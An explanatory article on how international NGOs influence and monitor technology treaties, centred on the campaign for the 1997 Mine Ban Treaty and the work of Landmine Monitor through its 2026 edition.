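# International NGOs in the making and monitoring of global technology rules

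## What international NGOs are and how they can affect rules

An international non-governmental organisation (INGO) is a non-profit body that is independent of governments and works across several countries. Examples include Amnesty International, which campaigns on human rights, and Greenpeace, which campaigns on the environment. Many INGOs deliver aid or run services. Others try to change the rules that governments and companies follow, including rules on which weapons an army may use or what an artificial intelligence (AI) company must disclose about its systems.

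INGOs can affect rules only by influencing those with the power to make or enforce them, usually governments but sometimes standards committees, courts or large customers. They cannot pass laws, sign treaties or order a company to stop. Their record with earlier technologies matters for AI because governments are now drafting AI rules, and both old and new NGOs want to help write those rules and check that companies obey them.

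### Which organisations count

*Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), a resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), defines an NGO as any organisation that was not set up by a government or by an agreement between governments. Governments may appoint some of its members, as long as they leave it free to express its views.

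"International" is harder to define. The Union of International Associations, which publishes a yearbook of such bodies, looks for roughly equal participation by at least three countries, judging this by factors such as the make-up of the board, meeting locations and sources of money. Its *Types of organization* (2023) classes an organisation whose members or managers all come from one country as "internationally-oriented national", even if the UN has accredited it. Political scientists often look at activity instead. The article *Explaining cooperation between IGOs and NGOs* (2012) defines NGOs as non-state, non-profit bodies with voluntary membership, and calls those politically active in more than one country INGOs. This looser usage suits technology rules better, since a small expert group with a single office can seek influence in many countries. A national non-profit that lobbies only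 its own legislature meets neither definition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) resembles an INGO but has a different legal status. Private individuals founded it in 1863 as an association under Swiss law, and an assembly of fifteen to twenty-five Swiss citizens still governs it. But states gave it specific tasks in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect the victims of war, and with those tasks a special legal standing. Debuf (2016), in *Tools to do the job*, counted 95 states that had agreements with the ICRC on its status and 103 countries where it had privileges and immunities. The ICRC has also gone before the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in its own name to claim a right to keep its information confidential. Ordinary NGOs lack international legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law) and are subject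 to the domestic law of each country where they operate. So even when governments heed the ICRC's opinion of a weapon, they might not heed the same opinion from an NGO.

Industry associations can also be confused with NGOs, because the UN accredits them as NGOs. The International Chamber of Commerce received consultative status in 1946, according to Devex's *UN consultative status for NGOs*. In a UN meeting report reposted by the website Investidura, Pakistan's delegate asked whether a trade association could qualify, and UN staff replied that many already had. Studies of technology rules should distinguish the two, since an association of AI companies represents the firms that a rule would bind. University laboratories are closer to NGOs in what they do. Some trace spyware on phones or test AI systems and publish the results. Legally, though, such a laboratory is normally part of its university,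 which employs the staff and decides whether the work continues.

### Consultation without a vote

The standing of NGOs at the UN rests on Article 71 of the United Nations Charter, under which ECOSOC "may make suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs concerned with matters within its competence. ECOSOC's 54 member states have one vote each. Other UN members, and specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization, may "participate, without vote", while NGOs can only be consulted. In its 1996 resolution, ECOSOC called the distinction between participation and consultation deliberate and fundamental. It also gave two purposes for consulting NGOs, which were to obtain expert advice and to hear organisations that "represent important elements of public opinion".

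NGOs do not get a vote because a treaty binds the states that join it, and those states must pay for it and carry it out. An NGO with a vote would help impose duties that it would never have to meet, without having won an election or received a mandate from any government.

Consultative status is the accreditation that lets an NGO attend UN meetings and sometimes speak at them. It has two grades, plus a separate list called the Roster. The numbers below come from Devex and date from August 2011.

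| Status | For whom | Main rights | Number, August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Large membership bodies concerned with most of ECOSOC's work | Attend public meetings, propose agenda items, submit statements of up to 2,000 words, ask to address the Council | 142 |
| Special | Bodies with expertise in a few of its fields | Attend public meetings, submit up to 500 words to the Council or 1,500 to its commissions, consult with the commissions | 2,406 |
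| Roster | Bodies that can contribute occasionally | Attend meetings in their own field, submit statements when invited | 988 |

The United Nations' *Number of NGO's in Consultative Status with the council* lists 40 accredited organisations for 1948, the first year it covers. By the end of 2024 there were 6,468 (United Nations, 2025). A committee of 19 states screens applicants and, every four years, reviews a report from each NGO with general or special status. It can also recommend that ECOSOC suspend or withdraw an organisation's status, and some governments have used this power against their critics.

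UN conferences, including those that negotiate treaties, have their own procedure for admitting NGOs. States decide on accreditation through the conference's preparatory committee. NGOs with consultative status are admitted as a rule, and others may apply if they disclose their finances, governing body and membership. Once admitted, an NGO may submit papers and, if the chair and the meeting agree, speak briefly. ECOSOC welcomed this participation on the understanding that it "does not entail a negotiating role". Meetings outside this framework adopt their own rules of procedure, so an NGO admitted to one meeting may not be admitted to another.

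States restrict NGO access most tightly at the decision stage. A single delegation may well gain from working with a friendly NGO, and may tell it about closed talks. But as *Explaining cooperation between IGOs and NGOs* points out, states deciding jointly whom to admit are unlikely to want NGOs present at that stage. An observer's influence therefore depends a good deal on having allies among the delegations.

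### From an NGO's action to a changed rule

NGOs affect technology rules through treaty negotiation, standard-setting and compliance monitoring. In each, their efforts lead to results in a different way and can fail at different points.

In treaty negotiation, an NGO usually begins by gathering evidence of a harm and proposing a rule against it, perhaps in draft treaty language. It then needs a government to take up the proposal, because only states can formally propose text. That government has to persuade others, and the negotiating states have to adopt the text under the applicable voting rule. If that rule is consensus, a single state can block it. After adoption, each state still decides whether to join, and those that join must change their laws or their military practice. Even if an NGO's proposal becomes a treaty, the most important states may ignore it.

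Technical standards are documents that specify how to build, test or manage a product, and they can change behaviour without any state ratifying them. To influence a standard, an NGO needs a seat on the committee that drafts it, in its own right or through a national standards body. Its experts comment on drafts, propose wording and attend meetings, often for years. Proposals the committee accepts become part of the published standard, which companies follow because customers demand it, because their products must work with everyone else's, or because a regulator accepts it as evidence of legal compliance. The obstacles are mostly a lack of expertise and the difficulty of staying involved for so long. A firm can assign paid engineers to a committee indefinitely, while an NGO may have one person to cover several committees.

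Monitoring starts from an existing promise in a treaty, a law or a company's voluntary pledge. The NGO collects evidence of what the government or company has done, compares it with the promise and publishes the result. Publication has an effect only if somebody acts on it. Other states may protest, a court may open a case, investors may sell their shares, or the violator may change course to avoid embarrassment. Naming and shaming, the practice of publicising a violation to make it more damaging for the violator, works through these reactions.

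Monitoring is weaker than verification, which is a formal procedure for establishing whether a party complies, usually with rights of access or inspection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear sites under agreements that the host state has signed. An NGO that studies satellite photographs of one of these sites is monitoring it, and the state does not have to let the NGO in or answer its questions. An NGO's evidence of a violation may be conclusive, but if it finds no violation, the party may be complying or may have hidden the violation where outsiders cannot look.

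### Theories of how influence works

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) explains why a government with no sympathy for a campaign might still adopt its demands. It describes a "life cycle" of norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour. In the first stage, emergence, committed advocates persuade a few states to accept a new standard. In the second, the "norm cascade", other states join largely because their peers have done so and staying out begins to hurt their reputation. In the last, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Votes for women took roughly this course. Campaigners won the argument in a few countries, many others followed, and hardly any government would reopen the question today. States' motives differ from stage to stage, so an NGO that is good at persuading the first few states may play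 little part in the later stages. The theory is better at describing norms that have spread than at predicting which will stall.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a more roundabout route in their 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders*. When a government refuses to listen to a local group, the group passes its information to allies abroad, who press their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the first government. This is called the "boomerang" because the complaint leaves the country and returns with more force. For example, a group that cannot publish evidence of police torture at home might give it to a foreign NGO that can raise it at a UN meeting. Samuel King, a researcher at the civil society alliance CIVICUS, argued similarly in an IPS opinion piece, *The UN NGO Committee* (2026), that for communities under repressive governments, UN access can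 decide whether their concerns reach the international record at all. The boomerang works only if the target government cares about foreign opinion, aid or trade, and a powerful state can often ignore it.

Both of these accounts emphasise moral persuasion and pressure. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, describe something closer to a trade. Officials of international organisations have small staffs and are unsure what effects their decisions will have. NGOs have useful information about policy options, the views of affected people and breaches of existing rules, and they usually provide it free in return for access to decision-makers. An environmental NGO might supply scientific data on a pollutant and get a hearing with the officials drafting the limits on it. Both sides know that the NGO will present its data in a way that favours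 its cause. Officials try to screen for this, but thorough screening would take too many resources, so they accept some bias in exchange for free information and make different decisions than they would have made alone.

Earlier writers held that an NGO quickly loses influence once others see it as partial or manipulative, but Tallberg and colleagues expect officials to treat NGOs as interest groups from the outset and to listen anyway. If they are right, an NGO most needs information that officials cannot easily get elsewhere. Such information would be hard for NGOs to supply in a field where companies hold most of the relevant data.

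A last idea, about monitoring, comes from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, who in 1984 distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms" in writing about the United States Congress. In a patrol, officials inspect a sample of activity on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. A fire alarm system relies on those affected to alert the authorities when they see something wrong. People who live downstream of a factory, for example, may notice dead fish months before the next official inspection. International organisations have good reason to rely on alarms. Tallberg and colleagues note that monitoring from above takes a lot of resources and is poor at finding violations on the ground, whereas NGOs tend to work closer to local people.

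NGOs can raise an alarm only about violations that somebody can see. On this reasoning, they have the advantage where knowledge of violations is spread among many people, as when soldiers abuse civilians in dozens of villages. If the only evidence sits on one company's servers, there may be no witnesses apart from its employees, and routine inspection with a right of entry looks much harder to replace.

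### The difficulty of proving influence

Each of these theories involves a claim about what would have happened without the NGO, which nobody can observe. An NGO's presence at negotiations is weak evidence that it influenced the outcome. If an NGO demands a ban, a group of governments supports it and the ban passes, the NGO may have persuaded those governments, or they may already have wanted the ban and welcomed a campaign that made it popular at home. The sequence of events looks the same in both cases.

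Accounts from the people involved are also unreliable. NGOs have reasons to claim victory, including the need to impress donors. Officials may praise civil society to make their decision look more legitimate, or deny its influence to appear independent. Success rates can mislead too, because a sensible NGO campaigns where success already seems likely. A high rate may therefore reflect good judgement about the odds more than any power to change them. Some influence leaves no trace, as when a government drops a bad proposal because it expects an outcry.

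Tallberg and colleagues describe research on NGO influence as having many case studies of single campaigns but few comparisons across organisations and issues, a gap they tried to narrow with a survey of more than 400 NGOs. Researchers also study well-known successes more than forgotten failures, and studies of successes alone cannot show whether losing campaigns used the same methods.

Better evidence exists, though it tends to support narrower claims. A researcher can compare successive drafts of a treaty and look for wording that an NGO proposed before any government did. Interviews with delegates who opposed the NGO are stronger evidence than interviews with its friends. A researcher can also make a rough comparison between two similar negotiations, one with NGOs present and one without, although they will always differ in other ways. Such evidence might establish that an NGO changed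 a clause, but separate evidence is needed to show that the clause changed what any government or company did.

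## The campaign to ban landmines, 1992–1997

An anti-personnel landmine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. Armies have used such mines since the American Civil War, mostly to protect positions and slow an enemy's advance. In December 1997 more than 120 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa that prohibits using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines. It was the first complete ban on a weapon already in widespread use. Kenneth Rutherford (2000) writes in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* that as late as 1994 all states still agreed that the weapon was legal. An NGO coalition had called for the ban in 1992, so the case is a good test of what NGOs can achieve.

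### From military tool to humanitarian problem

Governments had considered restricting mines once before. In 1973 the ICRC convened experts, who concluded that some uses of mines caused indiscriminate harm and called for talks on restrictions or even a prohibition. Erickson's *Changing History?* recounts that small states such as Sweden wanted prohibitions, which the superpowers opposed, and that the major powers blamed the harm on guerrillas and less developed armies. The talks produced a landmine protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework whose members decide by consensus. The protocol limited where and how armies could lay mines, but fifteen years later only 52 states had ratified it.

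In Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and elsewhere, armies and militias laid mines among civilians, sometimes to drive them off their land or to stop refugees from returning. The mines stayed live after the fighting ended. As the Cold War wound down, aid organisations gained access to these places and found that mines affected almost everything they did, from surgery to resettling refugees.

In 1991 two NGOs, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical organisation Medico International, decided to build a coalition for a total ban on landmines. They launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992 with Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group, a British organisation that clears mines. None of the six came from the traditional disarmament community.

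The coalition had no central office, and each national campaign chose its own methods. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, recalled in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that members kept in touch mainly by fax and telephone until well into 1996. She also recalled that the campaign often heard of developments before governments did. Officials therefore came to it for information, much as the exchange theory of Tallberg and colleagues would predict.

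The most useful information came from surgeons and deminers. ICRC hospitals found that 100 mine injuries required 103 units of blood, compared with 45 units for 100 war wounds of all kinds. A 1991 study of Cambodia counted more than 30,000 amputees among 8.5 million people, about one person in 280. Campaigners presented such figures alongside the stories of individual survivors, many of whom spoke at conferences.

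Estimates of the number of mines in the ground were much less reliable. An early estimate put 35 million mines in Afghanistan. The figure later fell to 10 million, and even that would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 mines a day for nine years. Estimates for the 1991 Gulf War started at 9 million mines, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. Rutherford, who sympathised with the campaign, wrote that NGOs had inflated many of their statistics and that journalists and officials had repeated them unchecked. UN and US government experts also published some very high totals. Hardly anyone challenged the numbers until the last months before the signing, when it was too late to matter politically. The exaggeration probably did little damage because the case for a ban rested on injuries, which doctors could count, rather than on the number of mines.

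The campaign also needed a legal argument. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a commander must weigh the expected military gain of an attack against the harm to civilians. NGOs argued that nobody can do this for a mine, because the person who lays it does not know when it will explode or who will be standing there. They added that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Robert Sherman, a US arms control official, replied that no shell or bomb can either, which is a fair objection. But he conceded that mines, unlike other weapons, remain dangerous long after a war, and the campaign's case depended mostly on that difference.

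Treating the mine as a humanitarian problem changed who counted as an expert. Diplomats would defer to their defence ministries on battlefield tactics, but a surgeon or a refugee worker could speak with at least as much authority on civilian injuries. ICBL leaders therefore argued that the military benefit of mines was too small to justify the harm, not that mines were useless, and they found soldiers who agreed. In March 1996 the ICRC published a study reaching that conclusion, endorsed by more than ten serving and retired officers. In April the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation sponsored an open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*, signed by fifteen retired military leaders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded Operation Desert Storm. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced his government's decision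 to ban mines.

### Leaving the consensus forum

The campaign first tried to change the existing treaty, the CCW. France had asked for a conference to review it (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention timeline, 2017), and the conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. The talks on mines failed there and resumed in Geneva, where they ended on 3 May 1996. By then more than 40 states supported a total ban, but Russia, India, China and the United States still wanted to keep their mines, and under the consensus rule any one of them could prevent a ban. The amended protocol tightened some restrictions but defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. A state could therefore claim that a mine had some other primary purpose.

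The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties, also works by consensus, and it made even less progress. In 1997 Mexico alone blocked an attempt to put landmines on the conference's agenda.

During the Geneva talks, the ICBL had begun inviting pro-ban governments to separate meetings. Williams remembered these meetings as tentative, with some NGOs worried that governments would take over the process and weaken it. At the third meeting, on the day the CCW review ended, Canada offered to host a strategy conference for states that wanted a ban. Canadian officials had found little common ground with Mines Action Canada, the national coalition of NGOs, in their first talks, but in 1995 and 1996 they had invited its representatives to join Canada's delegation to the review.

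Fifty states took full part in the conference, held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24 sent observers. They adopted a declaration in favour of a ban treaty at the earliest possible date. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting every government to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Delegations had no warning, and Williams wrote that even the truly pro-ban states were "horrified". The ICBL, the president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General endorsed the invitation at once. Governments that had just declared their support for a ban would have found it awkward to refuse.

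The negotiation that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, took place outside any UN forum. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes it from the position of two ICRC delegates. Austria circulated a first draft within weeks and revised it after a meeting of 111 governments in Vienna in February 1997. Germany hosted talks on verification in April. A core group of small and middle-sized states, eight by Erickson's count, coordinated the work with the ICBL and the ICRC. The ICBL also held regional conferences to recruit more governments. On the eve of the ICBL's February 1997 conference in Mozambique, South Africa announced an immediate national ban, and many other African states then came to support the process.

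Two procedural choices kept opponents from blocking the text. In June 1997, at a conference in Brussels, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration that the treaty must contain a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported this declaration, and so accepted the ban in principle, could vote on the details at the final negotiation in Oslo. There, a two-thirds majority could settle a matter if consensus proved impossible. Norway borrowed this rule from the negotiation of the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, so it was less new than it seemed to arms control diplomats.

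When negotiations move out of a consensus forum, the states that would have used their veto can stay away. How much their absence matters depends on the kind of rule. An agreement to cut nuclear arsenals would be of little use without the states that have the largest ones, but a ban on mines protects people wherever a member state stops laying them, even if its neighbours carry on. The ICRC made this argument in Oslo, adding that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had entered into force after only two ratifications. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have since urged states to negotiate outside the CCW in the same way, though the argument is harder to make for that technology.

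### The Oslo negotiation

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines in Angola and Bosnia. Press attention was intense. Jacob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired the conference, finished the work in less than the three weeks available.

The ICBL attended as an official observer, with the same formal status as the UN and the ICRC. Its representatives sat in the negotiations and could argue for wording, but they could not vote. This access was unusual because, as discussed in the first section, states prefer to negotiate alone. Unlike the ICRC, which had to remain neutral, the ICBL could criticize a government's position in public. The ICRC, in turn, could talk to military officers who would not have met with an NGO.

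The two organisations' influence is easiest to trace in particular clauses. At the Vienna meeting, both called for removing the word "primarily" from the definition of a mine. Governments there were about evenly divided, but Austria removed the word from its second draft and it stayed out. In exchange, the draft exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with them and, if sensitive enough, can also kill civilians.

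Following an ICBL proposal, negotiators added a duty to help mine survivors return to social and economic life, in addition to the medical care and rehabilitation that the ICRC had requested. This is the clearest case of NGO wording in the treaty. Arms control treaties did not normally mention victims, and no government had an evident military reason to want the clause. A stronger proposal, to list aid to victims among the treaty's general obligations, failed.

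The ICRC had more influence than the campaign on the rules for mine clearance. Some governments wanted no fixed deadline, and Britain suggested exempting land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind. The ICRC proposed keeping a ten-year limit while letting heavily mined countries apply for more time, and the conference agreed.

The ICBL wanted the treaty to bind every party to a conflict, including rebel groups. Colombia, which faced an insurgency, wanted the same. But the final text binds only states, which must punish violations by people under their jurisdiction.

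Several governments wanted the mine ban treaty to include inspections like those in earlier disarmament treaties. According to Rutherford, the NGOs preferred to leave out intensive verification because they expected more states to join if they did not have to fear intrusive inspections. The ICRC also urged governments not to let verification delay the ban. The treaty requires annual reports and allows fact-finding missions when doubts arise about compliance, but it has no routine inspections. NGOs soon set up Landmine Monitor to do some of the checking themselves.

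The United States joined the negotiation only in Oslo, with a package of five demands that it presented as take-it-or-leave-it.

| US demand | Outcome in Oslo |
|---|---|
| An exception for mines in Korea | Refused after long discussion |
| A definition that would exempt anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines | Refused |
| A delay before the treaty took effect | Delegates considered a transition period open to all states, but it was not enough to secure early US membership, and they dropped it |
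| A right to withdraw in a national emergency | Withdrawal on six months' notice, but with no effect until any armed conflict involving that state has ended |
| Stronger verification | Reports and fact-finding missions only |

The conference also rejected a US proposal to exempt foreign-owned mines on a member's territory from destruction.

NGOs worked hard against these demands. The campaign's US branch issued a press release mocking the proposed definition as a claim that a mine is not a mine "When It Is American". Williams thought the mere presence of NGOs in the negotiations had made compromise less likely. That may be true, but governments also had their own reason to refuse. When another state asked for permission to use mines in exceptional circumstances, the other participants refused because any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. The American demands also came late,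 after the participating states had committed to a comprehensive ban, and the United States had no veto. The same lobbying would probably have achieved much less under a consensus rule.

Governments signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) gives the number of signatory governments as 122, while Maslen and Herby give 121. The ICBL and Williams received that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it.

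### Did NGOs cause the treaty?

At the first Ottawa conference, Axworthy told the NGOs that they "are largely responsible for our being here today". Rutherford agrees and divides their work into two stages. NGOs first persuaded governments and the public that landmines were an important problem, then changed how governments thought about the weapon's effects and legality. His best evidence is that Soviet forces in Afghanistan and the warring sides in Cambodia laid mines heavily in the 1980s, but no international effort against landmines followed until NGOs took up the issue in the early 1990s.

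Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, goes further and argues that the campaign taught states what their security interests were. He emphasizes "grafting", in which campaigners attach a new rule to one that governments already accept, in this case the protection of civilians in war. If Price is right, the campaign helped produce governments' belief that they could do without mines, and it would be a mistake to treat that belief as a separate cause.

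There are reasons to treat these accounts with caution. Rutherford had testified at a US Senate hearing on landmines in 1994, and he calls any claim that states signed because of NGO agenda-setting "hypothetical". In his British example, Diana travelled to Angola with British NGOs in January 1997 and called for a ban, against government policy. Britain changed sides within months, but in between the Labour Party had won an election after promising a landmine ban. NGO pressure may explain why Labour made the promise and why it later gave up the exceptions it had first reserved, but a change of government would probably have moved British policy anyway.

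Erickson gives more weight to the end of the Cold War. In the 1970s the ICRC and several small states had made a similar case against mines and lost. Twenty years later the superpowers no longer set the arms control agenda, and smaller allies had more freedom to disagree with them. The comparison is useful, though too much changed between the two attempts to isolate one cause. The 1990s campaign also had far better evidence, partly because the end of the Cold War had opened the minefields to aid workers. Rutherford objects that the new freedom cannot explain why governments took up landmines and not, for example, child soldiers. That seems right. The end of the Cold War made a treaty of this kind possible, and NGOs had a lot to do with the choice of landmines.

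The pattern of signatures gives some support to the sceptical view that states gave up something they did not need. By March 1999, 12 of 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa had stayed out of the treaty, as had 21 of 35 in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 2 of 35 in the Americas. States that felt threatened tended to keep their mines. Public opinion does not explain the difference, since a Gallup survey found 83% support for signing in Russia and 82% in India, well above the 60% in the United States. Erickson writes that the large powers made little effort to block the treaty because mines had low strategic value for them.

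Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, rejects the view that only militarily useless weapons get banned. She argues that NGOs compared the military's own justifications with what the weapons did in practice, and moved the argument from closed meetings into public debate. The landmine record partly supports this. Eight of the twelve largest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years signed the ban, and the United States would hardly have fought for an exception in Korea if it thought mines were useless there. But the campaign could find generals to call mines dispensable because many officers already thought so. It would have had a much harder time banning a weapon that those officers considered decisive.

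The willing governments deserve at least as much credit as these background conditions. Austria wrote the drafts, Belgium and Norway hosted the decisive meetings, and Canada surprised the other governments by setting the deadline. Williams herself wrote that without committed governments the treaty would have remained "a utopian dream". But these governments were not already set on a ban. In Canada, where the record is fullest, officials at first shared little common ground with NGOs and adopted the ban after years of contact with them. NGOs were therefore probably necessary for a ban this early and this complete, but nothing suggests they could have won one without a government prepared to break with normal procedure.

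Krause (2014) reviewed several security campaigns in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* and concluded that campaigns need policy uncertainty, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships to succeed. The landmine campaign had all four, so its success cannot show which ones a later campaign could do without.

### Going ahead without the largest military powers

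The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign the treaty. Australia had warned in Brussels that it might become a "permanent partial solution", and would have preferred a treaty that every state could join. Such a treaty would not have been a ban, though, because these five states wanted to keep the weapon. The amended CCW protocol remained available to states outside the new treaty. Its rules are weaker, but unlike the treaty, it covers anti-vehicle mines.

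Some powers that did not join the treaty still changed their behaviour. China and Russia suspended exports, and the United States capped its stockpile and planned to stop using mines in 2006 if it could find alternatives. The number of countries producing mines fell from 54 to 16. The treaty did not cause all of this, since the US Congress had already halted exports in 1992 at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy and the Vietnam veterans. Russia also went on laying mines in Chechnya and Georgia. Erickson nevertheless judges that many of the states that refused to join the treaty have generally complied with its provisions.

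The United States' absence caused practical problems for its allies. NATO members that had joined the treaty disagreed about whether US forces could move mines across their territory. Canada declared on ratification that its soldiers could serve in UN operations beside troops who used mines, as long as the Canadians did not help them do so. Russia's absence took longer to have an effect. Its neighbours had given up a weapon that Russia kept, and when they came to fear an invasion, several withdrew from the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

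## How NGOs monitor the landmine and cluster munition treaties

The Mine Ban Treaty gives its members two ways to check on one another, but it has no inspectorate. Article 7 requires each state to send the UN a yearly transparency report on its stockpiles, its mined land and its progress in destroying the stockpiles and clearing the land. Article 8 lets a state that suspects another member of a breach ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to reply. If the reply does not settle the matter, the members can vote to send up to nine experts, and the suspected state must let them in.

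Such a mission would count as verification, but the members never sent one in the treaty's first 25 years. Formally accusing a fellow member is awkward for diplomats, and governments preferred to leave doubts to a committee of member states that talks to the government concerned. The yearly reports have a more obvious weakness, because a government laying mines in secret is unlikely to declare them.

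Thailand used the clarification procedure in July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border. It accused Cambodian troops of recently laying the mines, wrote to the Secretary-General on 24 July and sent more evidence in August. Cambodia said that the mines were old, and sent its formal reply in October. A British mine expert told Reuters that, judging by the photographs, the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reported both accounts without endorsing either. A year later, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the Monitor's editors had found evidence of mine use in the border region but still could not confirm who was responsible.

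### How Landmine Monitor works

The ICBL created Landmine Monitor in June 1998, before the treaty was in force, and has published a report every year since 1999. Its editors describe it as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but say it is not a formal inspection regime. The Monitor works mostly from public information and from what officials, deminers and aid workers are willing to tell its researchers, whom it does not send into war zones.

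An editorial team of twelve researched the 2025 edition from January to October. More than a dozen researchers contributed material on over 30 countries, with help from local campaigners. A committee that included five member NGOs reviewed the text. Human Rights Watch (2025) announced the report on 1 December, the day the treaty's members opened their annual meeting in Geneva, so delegates had it in time to question one another about it.

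Much of the work is comparing what a government has told different people. Somalia's transparency report for 2024 gave 122.9 square kilometres of land contaminated with anti-personnel mines. The answer to the Monitor's questionnaire for Somalia gave 0.91 square kilometres, plus 4.5 square kilometres of mixed contamination. The editors printed both figures and concluded that nobody could tell whether Somalia would meet its clearance deadline. A diplomat who read only the official report would not have known about the discrepancy.

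Casualties are harder to check. Some figures come from national mine action centres and clearance organisations, others from databases that collect local news reports. In Myanmar, where the army has fought a growing number of armed groups since its 2021 coup, the editors found that media close to the army report incidents blamed on its opponents, while media close to the opposition report incidents blamed on the army. Very few incidents appear in both. Requiring two independent sources for every casualty would therefore exclude most of the record, but without that rule the record may include some propaganda. The injury itself is usually easier to establish than who laid the mine.

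The editors first look at the type of mine to work out who used it. They have identified at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine that Russian forces have used in Ukraine since February 2022. Ukraine never stockpiled the PMN-4, one of these types, so finding one in Ukraine suggests that Russia used it. The POM-3, which detects footsteps through vibrations in the ground, is also exclusively Russian, and markings on one delivery canister gave 2021 as the year of production. The small plastic PFM-1 is much less informative because both armies have it. The editors relied largely on Ukrainian soldiers' own videos and posts for evidence of recent Ukrainian use, and could not verify the exact locations.

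Governments often cooperate, even some with a lot to hide. In 2019 an official of Myanmar's defence ministry told the Monitor that the army lays mines around its positions where its troops are few. Other governments put up with the criticism. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, and in 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines still listed both as in violation. Greece's long delay suggests that publicity is not a strong sanction, since the country was not at war and had no obvious reason to keep the mines. It began sending them to Croatia for destruction in 2024, then paused.

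Most members did much better. By the Monitor's count, 94 have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. It is hard to say how much of this the Monitor caused. Most of these states had just joined a treaty to get rid of the weapon, and would probably have destroyed their mines without an NGO watching. The Monitor's contribution is easier to see when it reports missed deadlines and figures that do not add up.

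Governments also make up most of the named donors to this monitoring. In 2025 the list included nine governments and the Holy See, alongside private donors. The United States, which never joined the landmine treaty, restricted its money to research on matters such as contamination, casualties and clearance. Its money therefore did not fund research on who uses, makes and transfers mines. That research covered two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine that the United States had announced in November and December 2024, seemingly reversing an export moratorium dating from 1992.

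### An allegation against Ukraine

The Monitor's account of mine use around Izium, a city in eastern Ukraine, shows how far evidence can support an allegation. Russian forces held the city from April to September 2022. Soon after they left, Human Rights Watch researchers spent three weeks in the district and interviewed more than 100 people, including victims, doctors and Ukrainian deminers. On 31 January 2023 the organisation reported that rockets carrying PFM mines had landed near Russian military positions in and around the city, and that the mines had killed or injured at least 11 civilians. Because both armies had these mines, the case against Ukraine depended on where the rockets fell and who controlled the area at the time.

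Ukraine's foreign ministry replied the same day that the authorities would study the findings. In March a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Ukrainian forces had likely carried out such attacks. The commission provided a more independent check than the Monitor could have, because Human Rights Watch co-founded the ICBL and sits on the committee that oversees the Monitor.

In June 2023 Human Rights Watch added physical evidence. A deminer had posted photographs of rocket remains from the region, including warhead sections of a type built only to scatter mines, with 312 mines in each rocket. One section had the Ukrainian word for "from" and the name of a Kyiv-based organisation written on it. The organisation had donated money to the war effort, and the person thought to run it had posted a picture of the same warhead section the previous August. Ukraine then promised to look into the reports.

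A year later Ukraine told the treaty's members that its security service had opened a pre-trial investigation into mine use by "unidentified military personnel". The members' compliance committee thanked Ukraine for its engagement and hoped to resolve the matter by November 2024. Ukraine has not updated the members on the investigation since then. In June 2025 it repeated that it was complying with the treaty, and in July it announced that it was suspending the treaty.

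The NGOs established to a reasonable standard that Ukraine, a member, had probably broken the treaty's central rule, and Ukraine would probably not have promised an inquiry without them. Other governments were then supposed to press Ukraine, but few wanted to do that to a country Russia had invaded. At least 46 countries besides Ukraine have condemned or expressed concern about Russia's use of mines in the war.

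### The 2026 edition and the limits of the count

The ICBL published the 2026 edition on 24 November. It recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other explosives left over from war, the highest total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that 1,955 were killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 whose fate is unclear. About 84% of the casualties were civilians. Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602.

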